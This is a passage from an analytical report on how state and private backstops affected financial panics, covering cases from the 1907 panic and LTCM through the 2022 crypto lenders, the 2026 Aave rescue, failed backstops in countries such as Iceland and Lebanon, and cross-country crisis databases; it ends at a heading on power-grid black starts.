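Haddad and colleagues did this with three-month options on a large bond fund, once for the last trading day before the announcement and once for the end of announcement day. They then matched outcomes by rank. Suppose the fund stood at 100 before the announcement, with a 10% chance of falling below 70, and had a 10% chance of falling below 94.5 afterward. The promise would then be worth 24.5 in that scenario, which is 35% of 70. This matching assumes that the Federal Reserve would not support bonds so strongly in a bad scenario that they ended up worth more than in a better one.

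The 10% is invented, but 35% is the actual estimate for a scenario in which bonds would otherwise have lost 30%. If bonds would have gained 10% without help, the expected support was about 1%. Overall, investors expected five times more support if conditions worsened than in the median scenario. This extra support accounts for about 53% of the first day's gain, or $275 billion.

Estimating how many bonds the Federal Reserve would have bought to support prices requires an assumption about how much purchases move prices. Haddad and colleagues assume that buying 1% of the market raises prices by 5%. On that assumption, the Fed would have bought about $500 billion of bonds if prices had fallen 30%, $80 billion if they had stayed level, and $16 billion if they had risen 10%. It actually bought close to $16 billion, in a market that had recovered. But 5% is the top of the range in the literature,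 and Haddad and colleagues cite only one estimate for corporate bonds, which is 0.3%. If buying 1% of the market raised prices by only 0.3%, a 35% rise would have required buying more than the entire market.

The expected purchases may therefore be only part of the explanation. If the worst prices would have come from investors selling bonds because they expected others to sell, a believable promise to buy could prevent those prices without any purchases, as in the Diamond and Dybvig model. Haddad and colleagues regard this as closely related to their account, since it still requires a central bank that could buy on that scale if it had to.

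Purchases probably have larger effects when markets are under stress, according to *Are the effects of QE and tightening state contingent*, a Bank of England paper. But to explain the option prices, buying 1% of the market in the bad scenario would have to raise prices by about 200%, far above any other estimate. If investors had generally become more willing to take risks that day, shares and riskier corporate bonds should also have jumped, but after controls they did not.

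Corporate bonds can lose value because interest rates rise, because companies look more likely to default, or because the market stops working and prices fall further than interest rates and default risk justify. Options on government bonds and on insurance against default show that investors expected support almost entirely for the third kind of loss, which fits the Federal Reserve's stated aim of keeping markets functioning.

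The pattern is weaker across eleven other announcements, where extra support in bad scenarios explains an average of 20% of the price reaction. It explains 46% for the American bank rescue of October 2008, 9% for Draghi's "whatever it takes" speech, and 37% and 20% for the two later announcements that set out OMT. The European figures are rougher because Haddad and colleagues had to use options on a share index rather than on Italian or Spanish bonds.

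### Does it matter whether the promise has a limit?

In *Whatever-It-Takes Policymaking during the Pandemic*, Dominguez and Foschi (2024) used press releases and news coverage to classify 166 announcements of asset purchases by 22 central banks in 2020 and 2021, 46 of them as open-ended. A central bank's first open-ended announcement lowered ten-year government bond yields by 0.25 percentage points more over two days than announcements with a stated limit. The difference was much smaller for later open-ended announcements.

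The result is suggestive at best. The 0.25-point difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it comes mostly from emerging economies. In advanced economies, the difference between open-ended and limited promises was about 0.05 points and could easily be chance, although it looks larger as a percentage of their much lower yields. Most of the first open-ended promises came in March and April 2020, when central banks were all acting at once. To two decimal places, the published estimates for first announcements are the same as those for days when other central banks also made announcements. Either the two groups contain the same announcements or someone copied a row by mistake. If they are the same, the study cannot separate the effect of a surprising promise from that of many central banks acting together.

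### From higher prices to less harm

A jump in prices within hours of an announcement is hard to explain as a recovery that was coming anyway. It is less certain how long the benefit lasted. If the panic would have ended by itself within a month, the promise saved only a month of high borrowing costs, which is worth much less than a reader of an event study would infer by assuming the panic would have continued. The gain can also disappear, as it did when thirty-year gilt yields returned to about 5% two weeks after the Bank of England stepped in. They fell for longer only after the government had dropped most of its tax cuts.

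Other measures arrived at nearly the same time in every case. On the day of the money-fund guarantee, the Federal Reserve announced a facility to finance purchases of the funds' assets, and the Treasury was proposing what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program. According to Money and Banking's *Fed's big stick lets it speak powerfully*, companies began issuing bonds again in 2020 once the Federal Reserve offered loans to bond dealers on 17 March, six days before it promised to buy bonds. The commentary gives the Federal Reserve great credit but attributes its success partly to "massive fiscal support". The 23 March promise still seems to have had an effect of its own, because the bonds it covered rose in price while similar bonds did not.

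Altavilla and colleagues tried to estimate how the fall in yields affected output by putting it into a model of four economies. In the model, activity, credit and prices rose significantly in Italy and Spain. Like the simulations of the American rescue, this result depends on how the model links finance to the rest of the economy.

Loan records give a less favourable picture. OMT raised the value of the government bonds that banks already held, which gave them capital without anyone deciding which banks needed it or how much. *Whatever It Takes* (Acharya, Eisert and colleagues, 2019) traces these banks' loans to firms. It finds that well-capitalised banks cut back on cheap loans to zombie firms, while banks that were still weak after the gain made more of them, much as Japanese banks had done after small capital injections. A preliminary version of the paper put such loans at about 8% of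 all lending in its sample after the announcement. By 2016, 15.5% of the zombie firms had defaulted, compared with 7.5% of the others.

Healthy firms also seem to have suffered. In an industry where the share of zombies rose by the average amount, healthy firms gave up investment equal to 12.5% of their capital, and their employment growth was 4.5% lower than it would have been without the rise. Some of this may reflect industries that were declining for other reasons. Acharya and colleagues still believe that OMT kept the euro together and probably averted a worse downturn, but they criticize governments for not also recapitalizing the weak banks directly.

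As with the American guarantees, a promise can carry a real risk even if nobody has to pay. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that the ECB's two bond programmes brought benefits of around €1 trillion but could have cost taxpayers in the stronger countries up to €275 billion. A promise can also cause problems later. After April 2020, the price of insurance against a crash in corporate bonds stopped moving with the price of insurance against a crash in shares, and the extra interest companies paid on their bonds fell to its lowest since at least 2010. Haddad and colleagues think this shows that investors expect another rescue, which may encourage companies to borrow too much.

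### What the successes have in common

The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England could each create the money they promised, but Ireland's government owed euros in 2008 and could not create them. The US Treasury cannot create money either. Its $50 billion was tiny compared with the funds it guaranteed, but it could borrow in dollars, and the Federal Reserve was lending alongside it.

Each institution could also cite a legal power, though some had to interpret it broadly. The Treasury used a fund Congress set up in the 1930s to steady the dollar's exchange rate, and Congress soon barred it from using the fund this way again. Opponents challenged OMT in court, and the European Court of Justice did not uphold it until 2015. Two other central banks, Brazil's and Chile's, could not promise to buy government debt in 2020 until the law changed.

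The panic was also larger than the losses behind it. Lehman's debt was just over 1% of Reserve Primary's assets, and most other funds held none. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute half of the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields to markets working better and only 37% to a lower risk of default.

Even then, an announcement may not be enough if sellers need cash immediately. Dominguez and Foschi cite research by Vissing-Jorgensen, who found that it was the actual purchases of US government bonds in March 2020 that brought yields down, because the sellers could not wait. British pension funds were in a similar position in 2022, which probably helps explain why the Bank of England had to spend almost a third of what it had offered.

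Four well-known successes cannot prove that these conditions are necessary, but one failure is evidence for the last one. In July 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to put public money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, arguing that if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to take it out. Congress agreed that month. Nobody doubted that the United States could provide the money, but the two companies had large losses on mortgages. The government took them over in early September and eventually put in almost $190 billion.

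## Private rescues without a state lender

The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1914, and crypto firms have never had one to borrow from. Panics in these settings are the closest available control group for studying state backstops, but an imperfect one, because private lenders stepped in and the state often helped in smaller ways.

### How clearing-house loan certificates worked

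A clearing house is an association of banks that settles each day what its members owe one another, mostly from customers' cheques. American banks normally paid these balances in cash. Suppose that during a panic a bank owes the other members $100,000 and has $100,000 in its vault, while depositors are queuing outside. It cannot pay both, but certificates gave it a way out:

1. The bank pledges loans or securities worth $133,000 to a committee of the clearing house.
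2. The committee checks them and issues $100,000 of certificates, on which the bank pays interest.
3. The bank gives the certificates to the members it owes, which have agreed to accept them instead of cash.
4. It uses the $100,000 in its vault to pay depositors.
5. When its own borrowers repay it, it redeems the certificates and gets its collateral back.

*Clearing House Currency*, published by the Cato Institute, reports that clearing houses usually required collateral worth 133% of the loan. The New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity* reports about the same margin in the panic of 1884, with interest at 6%. If a borrower defaulted and its collateral fell short, the other clearing house members shared the loss. Gorton and Tallman (2015) report that clearing houses also stopped releasing information about individual banks during a panic, so depositors could no longer identify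 the weakest one.

The certificates did not create money that a depositor could spend. *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* argues that the certificates were in effect loans between member banks. The bank in the example keeps its $100,000 only because other banks go without cash they expected, so certificates help much less when every member faces a run. Moen and Tallman's *Close but Not a Central Bank* agrees with critics that New York issued too few certificates to make a big difference, probably because banks had to request them and put up collateral.

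### The panic of 1907

After two speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company in October 1907, depositors ran on the banks connected with them. According to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*, the New York Clearing House examined those banks, declared them solvent, lent to them and forced out their managers. That ended the runs on the Clearing House's members.

The panic then spread to the trust companies, which took deposits as banks did but held only about 5% of them in cash, compared with 25% at national banks. Most trusts did not belong to the Clearing House, which reserved its resources for members. It therefore refused on 21 October to lend to Knickerbocker Trust, the country's second-largest trust. The banker J. P. Morgan sent someone to inspect Knickerbocker's books, but the inspector could not tell in the time available whether it was solvent, so Morgan also refused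 to lend. Knickerbocker closed the next day after paying out nearly $8 million. Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016) compares its closure with the failure of Lehman Brothers.

Trusts lent to stockbrokers, so the runs soon affected the stock exchange. The interest rate on brokers' overnight loans rose from 9.5% to 70% on the day Knickerbocker closed and to 100% two days later. Morgan then changed his mind and raised about $25 million from the banks to keep the exchange open. In early November he kept the trust companies' presidents in his library overnight until they promised another $25 million for the weakest trusts. The Trust Company of America survived, though its depositors kept withdrawing money for two weeks.

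The Clearing House did not begin issuing certificates until 26 October. It eventually issued about $100 million, and Tallman and Moen find that the largest banks took more than they needed, which helped to supply the rest of the market. Also on 26 October, its members restricted cash withdrawals. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model, this also shut out customers who really needed cash. Cash became worth more than money in a bank account, which drew in gold from abroad. Moen and Tallman think the gold was instrumental in the recovery, but enough to match the certificates did not arrive until late December.

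The state did provide some support. The Treasury deposited about $25 million of public money in New York's national banks during the worst week, and the authorities tolerated the illegal restrictions on withdrawals. Moen and Tallman note that the Treasury had also intervened in earlier panics, guided by the intuition of whoever was secretary.

Industrial output fell by 17% in 1908 and real national output by 12%, but the economy recovered in little over a year. The 12% fall is close to the one Blinder and Zandi simulated for 2008 without any policy response. It only weakly supports their estimate because a recession had begun before the panic, output figures for the period are rough, and the economy of 1907 had almost none of the automatic stabilisers that remain in their simulation. The quick recovery fits Baker's view that the damage from a financial collapse is short-lived.

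A comparison within New York is more direct. Between August and December, the city's trust companies lost over 36% of their deposits, while deposits at national banks rose. The banks' membership of the Clearing House probably explains some of this difference. But the difference exaggerates the benefit of membership, because money that moved from a trust to a bank counts as both a loss for the trusts and a gain for the banks, and because the trusts held less cash and never restricted withdrawals. Still, Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908 with only $2.4 million of new capital, which suggests that a loan in October might have saved it.

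### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that had borrowed more than $100 billion, mostly to bet that small gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close. After Russia defaulted in August 1998, the gaps widened, and by late September the fund had lost most of its capital. It estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose a combined $3–5 billion if it failed.

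The New York Fed called the main firms to its offices and let them negotiate a rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. On 23 September 1998, 14 of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. Eleven paid $300 million each and the other three paid less. The Federal Reserve lent nothing. The firms wound the fund down over the next year or so and got their money back.

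The rescue was worthwhile for the firms as a group, but each would have done best by letting the others pay. Bear Stearns, which processed the fund's trades, refused to contribute and benefited anyway. If a few more firms had refused, the rest might have withdrawn. The New York Fed had no power to make anyone pay, but it brought the firms into one room, where everyone saw who was refusing.

It is unclear how much damage the rescue prevented. The fund might have found a buyer without the 14 firms, since Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG had made a rival offer that day, which lapsed. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times in the following eight weeks because markets remained strained, and those cuts may have calmed markets more than the rescue did.

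### The crypto lenders of 2022

Crypto lenders took in customers' digital coins, paid interest on them and lent them to traders. They had no deposit insurance or lender of last resort. In June 2022 Three Arrows Capital, a large borrower, defaulted, and customers rushed to withdraw. Sam Bankman-Fried, who controlled the exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, offered to help, and some commentators compared him to J. P. Morgan.

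Alameda offered the lender Voyager credit worth about $500 million. Voyager drew $75 million of it and filed for bankruptcy within three weeks. FTX offered another lender, BlockFi, up to $400 million, which kept it open until the autumn. But Alameda had been spending FTX customers' money, and in November FTX and Alameda collapsed with about $8 billion missing. BlockFi went bankrupt the same month, with around $1 billion tied up in the two firms.

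Alameda was also a poor rescuer for Voyager because it owed Voyager more than $300 million. Morgan also had his own interests to protect, but he had the money for a rescue. A rescue by an insolvent firm can be worse than no rescue because it persuades customers to wait while the losses grow.

The state largely stayed out, and the wider economy was barely affected. That does not show that a banking collapse would be harmless, because these lenders financed speculation rather than payrolls. But the losses reached a few ordinary banks. Silvergate, which served crypto firms, lost about two-thirds of those customers' deposits in late 2022 and announced in March 2023 that it would close. Signature Bank, which also had many crypto customers, failed days later, and the government then stepped in.

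### Decentralised finance in 2026

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of lending and trading programs that run on blockchains with little human intervention. Aave, the largest lender, accounts for about 60% of DeFi lending, according to Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run*. The collateral it accepted included rsETH, a token that Kelp DAO issued to customers who deposited the cryptocurrency ether.

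On 18 April 2026 hackers, widely thought to be North Korean, forged a message to the system that moves rsETH between blockchains. They took tokens worth $292 million, the largest loss among the 135 incidents in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026). They pledged most of the tokens on Aave and borrowed ether against them. Users withdrew over $8 billion from Aave in two days, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*. Stablecoin pools there then emptied, so the remaining depositors could not withdraw.

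Aave and other DeFi firms formed a coalition called DeFi United to cover the shortfall. TokenLogic set out the plan on Aave's behalf in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update* (2026). After Kelp had recovered some of the tokens, about 120,000 ether, worth roughly $276 million, was still missing.

| Where the ether was to come from | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ether already frozen, or recoverable from the attacker's positions | about 45,000 |
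| Loan from Mantle, a network backed by the exchange Bybit | up to 30,000 |
| Aave's treasury | 25,000 |
| Gifts already pledged by other firms and individuals | 14,570 |
| Further gifts still needed | about 5,500 |

The coalition expected to recover the 45,000 ether but could not use it yet, so it arranged short-term loans to cover this liquidity problem. The other 75,000 was a loss, and much of it fell on Aave, which would also have to repay Mantle. Whale Alert's *Aave DAO asked to commit 25,000 ETH to coordinated rsETH recovery* (2026) reports that Mantle wanted 5% of Aave's revenue and at least $11 million of its tokens as security for a loan of up to three years.

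Self-interest held the coalition together. Lido, another DeFi firm, considered giving up to 2,500 ether, but only as part of a package that covered the entire shortfall. One of its products stood to lose up to 9,000 ether if the shortfall remained, according to CryptoPotato's *Aave Mobilizes DeFi Giants to Contain $292M KelpDAO Fallout*.

The coalition still needed the courts. Families with $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the ether that one blockchain's security council had frozen. A US federal judge allowed the ether to be moved to Aave but preserved the families' claim, so Aave may still have to give it to them, according to COINTURK's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH’yi Aave’ye taşıyacak*.

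Some Aave members objected to paying for a mistake before correcting it. Aave had let users borrow up to 93% of the value of their rsETH, and one member wanted stricter collateral rules as a condition of paying the 25,000 ether. TokenLogic replied that this would cause delay, brought the vote forward and left the rules for later. The New York Clearing House had been tougher in 1907, when it removed the managers of the banks it helped. The head of risk at Spark, a rival lender, told Bloomberg that the bailout would encourage people who try to increase their returns by repeatedly borrowing and redepositing.

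The coalition announced on 27 April that it had enough pledges, and Kelp restored the last of the tokens on 25 May, according to CryptoNinjas' *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026). The rescue repaired the loss but did not stop the run. Assets on Aave fell from $26.4 billion before the theft to about $11.9 billion in June, and were still only $14.9 billion in August. Falling crypto prices may explain part of this. A fund manager quoted by Bloomberg thinks the run would have been far bigger without the rescue, which is plausible but untested. DeFi United took nine days just to gather pledges, whereas the Atlanta Fed's cash reached Tampa on the day of the run there in 1929.

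A firm with enough money can act faster alone. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, doubted that its insurance fund could cover the loss. Binance suspended withdrawals for about three days and covered the loss with company funds, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). The Block relied on snapshots of Binance's reserves, which do not show all of its debts. Two stablecoin issuers also froze about $2.4 billion of the stolen money, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). The theft was only about 4% of Binance's holdings, so the case offers little evidence of what happens when a loss exceeds what the firm can pay.

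### Where private rescues stop

Rescuers have to find out quickly whether a firm is solvent. The New York Clearing House could judge its members within days because it already supervised them, while Morgan's inspector had to start from nothing at Knickerbocker. LTCM let its rescuers inspect its books. In the Aave case, outsiders could work out the size of the shortfall because blockchain records are public. But in 2022 they could not see from those records that Alameda was spending FTX customers' money, because FTX kept customer balances on private books.

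Small groups with a lot to lose also find it easier to agree, especially if someone they can't ignore brings them together. But these conditions are not enough. In September 2008 the New York Fed again called in the heads of the main Wall Street firms, to save Lehman Brothers. They examined its assets and tentatively agreed to finance tens of billions of dollars of the worst ones so that the British bank Barclays could buy the rest. British regulators would not approve the purchase in time, and no private firm could guarantee Lehman's debts in the meantime. Several of these firms were soon in trouble themselves. A group of firms can share one member's loss but cannot absorb a loss that hits them all at once, which would matter if AI developers tried to form such a group.

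A club also has little reason to help outsiders until their failure threatens its members, and by then a run may be under way. Moen and Tallman argue that the panic of 1907 changed how New York's Clearing House bankers saw the value of a central bank, because it had taken hold among trust companies that the Clearing House did not cover. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

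## Comparisons across countries, including states whose backstops failed

A single crisis cannot show how backstops usually perform, so economists have built databases covering hundreds of crises. These record fairly reliably what governments did and how the economy fared afterwards, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the government's actions affected the economy.

### Two databases

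Metrick and Schmelzing (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2026) sort 1,946 interventions in 143 countries into 20 categories. Emergency lending makes up 29%, guarantees 16% and capital injections 15%. The data include measures that governments announced or authorised but never carried out, so these shares describe what governments decided to do rather than how much they spent.

The mix of interventions has changed a good deal. Before 1945, more than half were loans or rule changes, such as closing the banks for a few days. Since 2000, more than a quarter have been capital injections. The sums have also grown, according to slides by Metrick and Schmelzing (2022), *Banking-Crisis interventions, 1257-2019*. Among the interventions whose cost they could find, direct public spending averaged 2.2% of GDP before 1880 and 11.5% after 1980. Emergency lending rose from 1.6% to 14.2%.

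Banking trouble has become more common over the same centuries. In the late 1600s, countries with some form of bank stress accounted for 1.7% of advanced-economy output in an average year. Since the early 1970s the figure has been 20.2%. The rise is consistent with backstops encouraging banks to take risks, but finance has also grown enormously and records have improved. Many episodes are also in the database because a government intervened, so the figure could rise if governments intervened more readily. Metrick and Schmelzing reply that they also count crises in which nobody intervened. This solves only part of the problem, because small crises that governments ignored leave fewer records.

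Laeven and Valencia cover only the years since 1970, but they record outcomes in more detail. In the median crisis, central-bank lending peaked at 20% of the banks' deposits and foreign debts. Apart from guarantees, rich and poor countries used much the same measures, though poorer ones tended to keep lending to banks for longer before recapitalizing or closing them. The median output loss was 32% of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 11% elsewhere, perhaps because richer economies depend more on their banks.

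Laeven and Valencia calculate these losses by extending a country's earlier growth trend over the first four years of the crisis and adding up the yearly shortfalls, so a country can show a loss without any fall in output. If an economy that had been growing by 7% a year slows to 3%, for example, the shortfalls add up to 36% of a year's GDP after four years. A country that had an unsustainable boom before its crisis will therefore show a large loss even if its recession was mild.

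### Why rescued economies can look worse

Imagine 100 crises, half of them severe and half mild. A severe crisis costs 30% of GDP without help and 20% with it, and a mild one costs 6% without help and 4% with it. Help therefore reduces every loss by a third. Governments step in mostly when things look bad:

| | Severe crises | Mild crises | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State helped | 40, losing 20% each | 10, losing 4% each | 16.8% |
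| State did not help | 10, losing 30% each | 40, losing 6% each | 10.8% |

Someone who compares the two averages will wrongly conclude that help adds 6 points to the loss. The error grows if help ends the ten mild crises so quickly that nobody lists them, because the average loss with help then rises to 20%.

Comparing severe crises only with other severe ones may not solve this, because effective help can reduce bad loans and bank closures, making a severe crisis look mild in the data.

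Most crises enter Laeven and Valencia's database partly because the state intervened heavily, which leaves few crises without heavy intervention for comparison. They do not try to overcome this problem. They describe output losses as occurring around banking crises, and warn that other shocks may have caused some of those losses.

Metrick and Schmelzing's data are a little more useful, because the 455 episodes they added to earlier lists probably include some successful rescues. They don't test which interventions work, but they hope other researchers will find natural experiments in the data. They find some evidence that losses were smaller in countries with flexible exchange rates or democratic governments. Many of these crises happened together, which they cannot adjust for, so the evidence is weaker than the number of crises suggests.

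The same difficulty affects cost estimates. *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises* examines 65 crises since 1980 and finds that they cost governments more where the banking sector was large and where the state guaranteed bank debts. Guarantees may have raised the cost by making taxpayers pay creditors who would otherwise have lost money, as in Ireland. But governments may also have given guarantees mainly when the cost was going to be high anyway.

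### What stopping a run cannot save

Even a perfect guarantee would not prevent all the damage. In *Banking Crises without Panics*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020) collected bank share prices for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, many of them from old newspapers. They identified the years in which bank shares lost more than 30%, then read historical accounts to see whether creditors had also run.

Three years after such a crash in bank share prices, GDP was on average 3.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and bank credit was 5.7 percentage points lower relative to GDP. After crashes without a panic, GDP was still 2.9% lower, and credit had also contracted substantially. MIT News' *Not all banking crises involve panics* gives 2.7% for GDP after crashes without a panic, based on the version of the paper published in 2021. The estimates control for the share prices of other companies, which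 helps to separate trouble at the banks from a general slump.

Crashes with a panic must therefore have cost more than 3.4%. If they made up half of all crashes, their average cost would be about 3.9%, only 1 percentage point more than for crashes without one. Stopping the panic might save less than that, because panics are probably more likely when banks' losses are larger.

The state kept many of the quiet crises from becoming panics. Baron and colleagues found that regulators had often let weak banks carry on, or that creditors had expected a rescue or already received one. Their examples include Spain from 1977 to 1982 and Japan for most of the 1990s. In these cases the backstop prevented a run, but the banks were still short of capital and cut their lending. A guarantee can prevent the extra damage from a panic, but banks need new capital, preferably early, to limit the rest.

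Baron and colleagues also argue that bank losses usually cause panics, rather than the reverse. On average, the panic came seven months after bank shares had fallen by 30%. This suggests that the losses came first, though shares also fall when investors expect a run. An earlier version of the study, *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises* (2019), provides better evidence, since panics without a crash in bank shares were not followed by significant falls in output or credit. But some of those panics may have been harmless because a central bank ended them quickly, which would suggest that backstops work.

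### Six failures

The state's backstop fell short for a different reason in each of the six crises below. The last two columns come from Laeven and Valencia, whose data do not go back to the 1930s.

| Crisis | Debt or bank size beforehand | Fall in output | Four-year output loss, % of GDP | Gross fiscal cost, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1930–33 | Federal debt about 16% of GDP | 26%, 1929–33 | – | – |
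| Indonesia, 1997–98 | Public debt about 25% of GDP | 13% in 1998 | 69 | 57 |
| Argentina, 2001 | Public debt about 50% of GDP | 11% in 2002 | 71 | 10 |
| Iceland, 2008 | Bank assets about 10 times GDP | About 10%, 2008–10 | 35 | 38 |
| Cyprus, 2013 | Bank assets about 7 times GDP | About 6% in 2013 | 59 | 18 |
| Lebanon, since 2019 | Public debt over 170% of GDP | Almost 40%, 2019–24 | 134 | Not available |

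**The United States** could have afforded a much larger backstop. The Atlanta Reserve Bank showed in Mississippi that lending could save banks, but the Federal Reserve as a whole did little in the first panics. In October 1931 it raised interest rates to stop gold leaving the country, during another wave of bank failures. It began buying government bonds on a large scale only in the spring of 1932, and stopped that summer. A new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, lent to banks from early 1932, but Congress then had it report the borrowers' names, and their publication made banks reluctant to ask for help. Depositors at failed banks lost about $1.3 billion, little more than 1% of 1929 GDP. Bank failures therefore did most of their harm indirectly, by destroying credit and frightening other depositors, though they were only one cause of the Depression.

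**Indonesia** closed 16 banks on 1 November 1997 and promised to repay their depositors only up to 20 million rupiah, then about $6,000. Customers of other private banks thought theirs might be next and moved their money to state and foreign banks. In late January 1998 the government guaranteed the liabilities of all domestic banks. By Laeven and Valencia's dates, the guarantee came two months after the crisis began, compared with three months in South Korea. It was late mainly because it followed the closures, which had already shown depositors that the state would let some of them lose money. Even with this guarantee, depositors ran on the largest private bank, which belonged to an associate of President Suharto, during the riots that brought him down in May 1998.

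Taxpayers bore most of the cost of rescuing Indonesia's banks, and inflation of nearly 80% in 1998 also reduced the value of savings. Metrick and Schmelzing list Indonesia's emergency lending, at 56.8% of GDP, as the largest in their sample. Laeven and Valencia give the same figure for the gross fiscal cost, which excludes emergency loans, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

**Argentina** had a small banking system, with deposits of about 30% of GDP, mostly in dollars. The law fixed the peso at one dollar and limited how many pesos the central bank could create. The central bank therefore could not lend freely in either currency. In December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, and later that month it defaulted on its debt. It then abandoned the fixed exchange rate and converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, but most dollar loans at 1.00.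 By mid-2002 a dollar cost more than 3.50 pesos, so 1.40 pesos was worth less than 40 cents. Savers and foreign bondholders bore much of the loss, while many borrowers gained. The state gave banks bonds to cover the gap between the two conversion rates, which helps explain why recapitalizing them cost it 9.6% of GDP.

**Iceland's** three main banks had grown far beyond what the state could support. A 10% shortfall on their assets would have equalled a year's GDP, and most of their debts were in foreign currencies. On 29 September 2008 the government announced that it would buy 75% of one of them, Glitnir. This alarmed investors, who now doubted the state as well as the banks, and all three had collapsed by 9 October. An emergency law put depositors ahead of other creditors. The government moved domestic business into new banks, guaranteed domestic deposits, and left most of the foreign debts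 with the old banks. Foreign creditors lost several times Iceland's GDP.

**Cyprus** used the euro, so it depended on the ECB for emergency cash and on other governments for loans. Its banks had lost heavily on Greek government bonds. In March 2013 the other euro-area governments and the Cypriot president agreed on a rescue that would have taken 6.75% of deposits below €100,000, which deposit insurance supposedly protected, and 9.9% of larger ones. The Cypriot parliament rejected it. The ECB then said it would cut off emergency lending within days unless Cyprus agreed to a rescue programme. The second deal spared insured depositors, closed the second-largest bank, and turned 47.5% of uninsured deposits at the largest bank into shares. Banks stayed shut for nearly two weeks, and domestic limits on withdrawals and transfers lasted 14 months.

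**Lebanon's** banks had lent most of their depositors' dollars to the central bank and the government, which could not repay them, so the state and the banks collapsed together. The banks closed for two weeks in October 2019 and afterwards rationed dollars as they chose, with no law on who should be paid first. Laeven and Valencia record no guarantee, nationalization or recapitalization. They cite an IMF estimate of about $70 billion in losses, more than three times Lebanon's GDP in 2022. Ordinary depositors have borne most of the losses so far, by withdrawing small sums at exchange rates far below the market rate, while well-connected customers moved money abroad. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to repay up to $100,000 per depositor over four years and to give larger depositors long-term securities for the rest. Lebanon entered 2026, the seventh year of the crisis, still without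 a law on who would bear the losses.

### Did failure make the outcome worse?

In Laeven and Valencia's data, all five crises in which the state's backstop failed had output losses above the median for countries of similar income. This is weak evidence, because these cases are well known partly for having gone badly. Comparing the affected countries with neighbours that faced similar shocks is fairer, though still rough.

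| Backstop failed | Output loss | Neighbours in similar trouble | Output loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 1997 | 69 | Thailand, South Korea, Malaysia | 109, 58, 31 |
| Argentina, 2001 | 71 | Uruguay | 66 |
| Iceland, 2008 | 35 | Ireland | 108 |
| Cyprus, 2011 | 59 | Greece, Spain, Portugal | 65, 39, 35 |

Output losses show no clear pattern across these countries. Thailand guaranteed its banks' creditors in August 1997, a month after its crisis began, and lost much more output than Indonesia. Uruguay lost nearly as much as Argentina, although it repaid dollar deposits in dollars as promised, with some delay and a large loan from abroad. The figure for Cyprus covers 2011 to 2014, so it includes two years before the rescue terms did any harm.

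The comparison has two serious weaknesses. The loss figures depend heavily on growth before the crisis, and Thailand and Ireland had both been booming. If we instead compare how far output fell in each country's worst year, Indonesia looks worse than Thailand, with a fall of about 13% against 8%. The neighbours also differed in many other ways. Indonesia's government fell in the middle of its crisis, and Argentina had been in recession since 1998. With so few cases, neither measure can show how much the failure of a backstop added to the damage.

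There is better evidence that a crisis is worse when the state defaults. In the 2013 edition of their database, Laeven and Valencia found that output losses tend to be larger in sovereign debt crises than in banking crises. Lebanon had both kinds of crisis at once and lost more output than any other country in the two tables. Here too, causation can run both ways, since a deep recession can push a government into default.

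### Iceland's recovery

Iceland is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that a state has to rescue its banks. It let banks ten times the size of its economy fail, yet its output loss was a third of Ireland's. Both countries had gross fiscal costs of 37.6% of GDP, but Iceland later recovered much of its spending when the failed banks' estates paid the government for permission to take money out of the country.

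Part of the contrast arises because Laeven and Valencia measure losses against each country's pre-crisis trend. Output fell by roughly a tenth in both countries, but Ireland's trend was much steeper because it had grown so fast before 2008. Iceland therefore did about as well as Ireland during the slump, rather than three times better. This still weakens the case for Ireland's guarantee, which was supposed to make the crisis milder.

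Iceland also had its own currency. The krona lost about half its value against the euro, which helped exporters and later attracted tourists. The government could restrict capital flows to stop the krona falling further, and kept some restrictions until 2017. Metrick and Schmelzing find that losses tend to be smaller under flexible exchange rates, which fits this explanation. But the krona's fall also made imports more expensive and increased the debts of people who had borrowed in foreign currencies.

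Iceland still provided a backstop for domestic banking. The state guaranteed domestic deposits and spent 24% of GDP on recapitalization, so people could keep using their bank accounts and cards, but it let the rest of the banks' business fail. This suggests that a state too small to save its banks can still limit the damage if it can separate the services its economy needs from the banks' other business within days. Iceland managed this partly because its public debt had been under 30% of GDP before the crisis, so it could still borrow.

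Iceland could also leave much of the loss with foreigners, including German banks, which were among the largest creditors. Iceland's GDP does not reflect those foreign losses. They were large for Iceland but small for the creditors' countries, which absorbed them without a new panic. A large country could not count on that happening, because its banks' losses would be much bigger. If the United States had let its main banks default in 2008, much of the loss would have fallen on American pension funds, companies and other banks, and the foreign share would have been large enough to spread the crisis abroad. Lebanon could not copy Iceland either, because most of its banks' creditors were its own depositors.

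## Restarting power grids, and the failure in Puerto Rico

A state that can afford its promises may still be unable to carry them out. After a blackout, workers have to start the power stations in the right order and repair the lines, and money helps only if it can buy crews and equipment in time. Grids are useful evidence on backstops because engineers understand the physical limits on restoring power fairly well.

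### How a black start works

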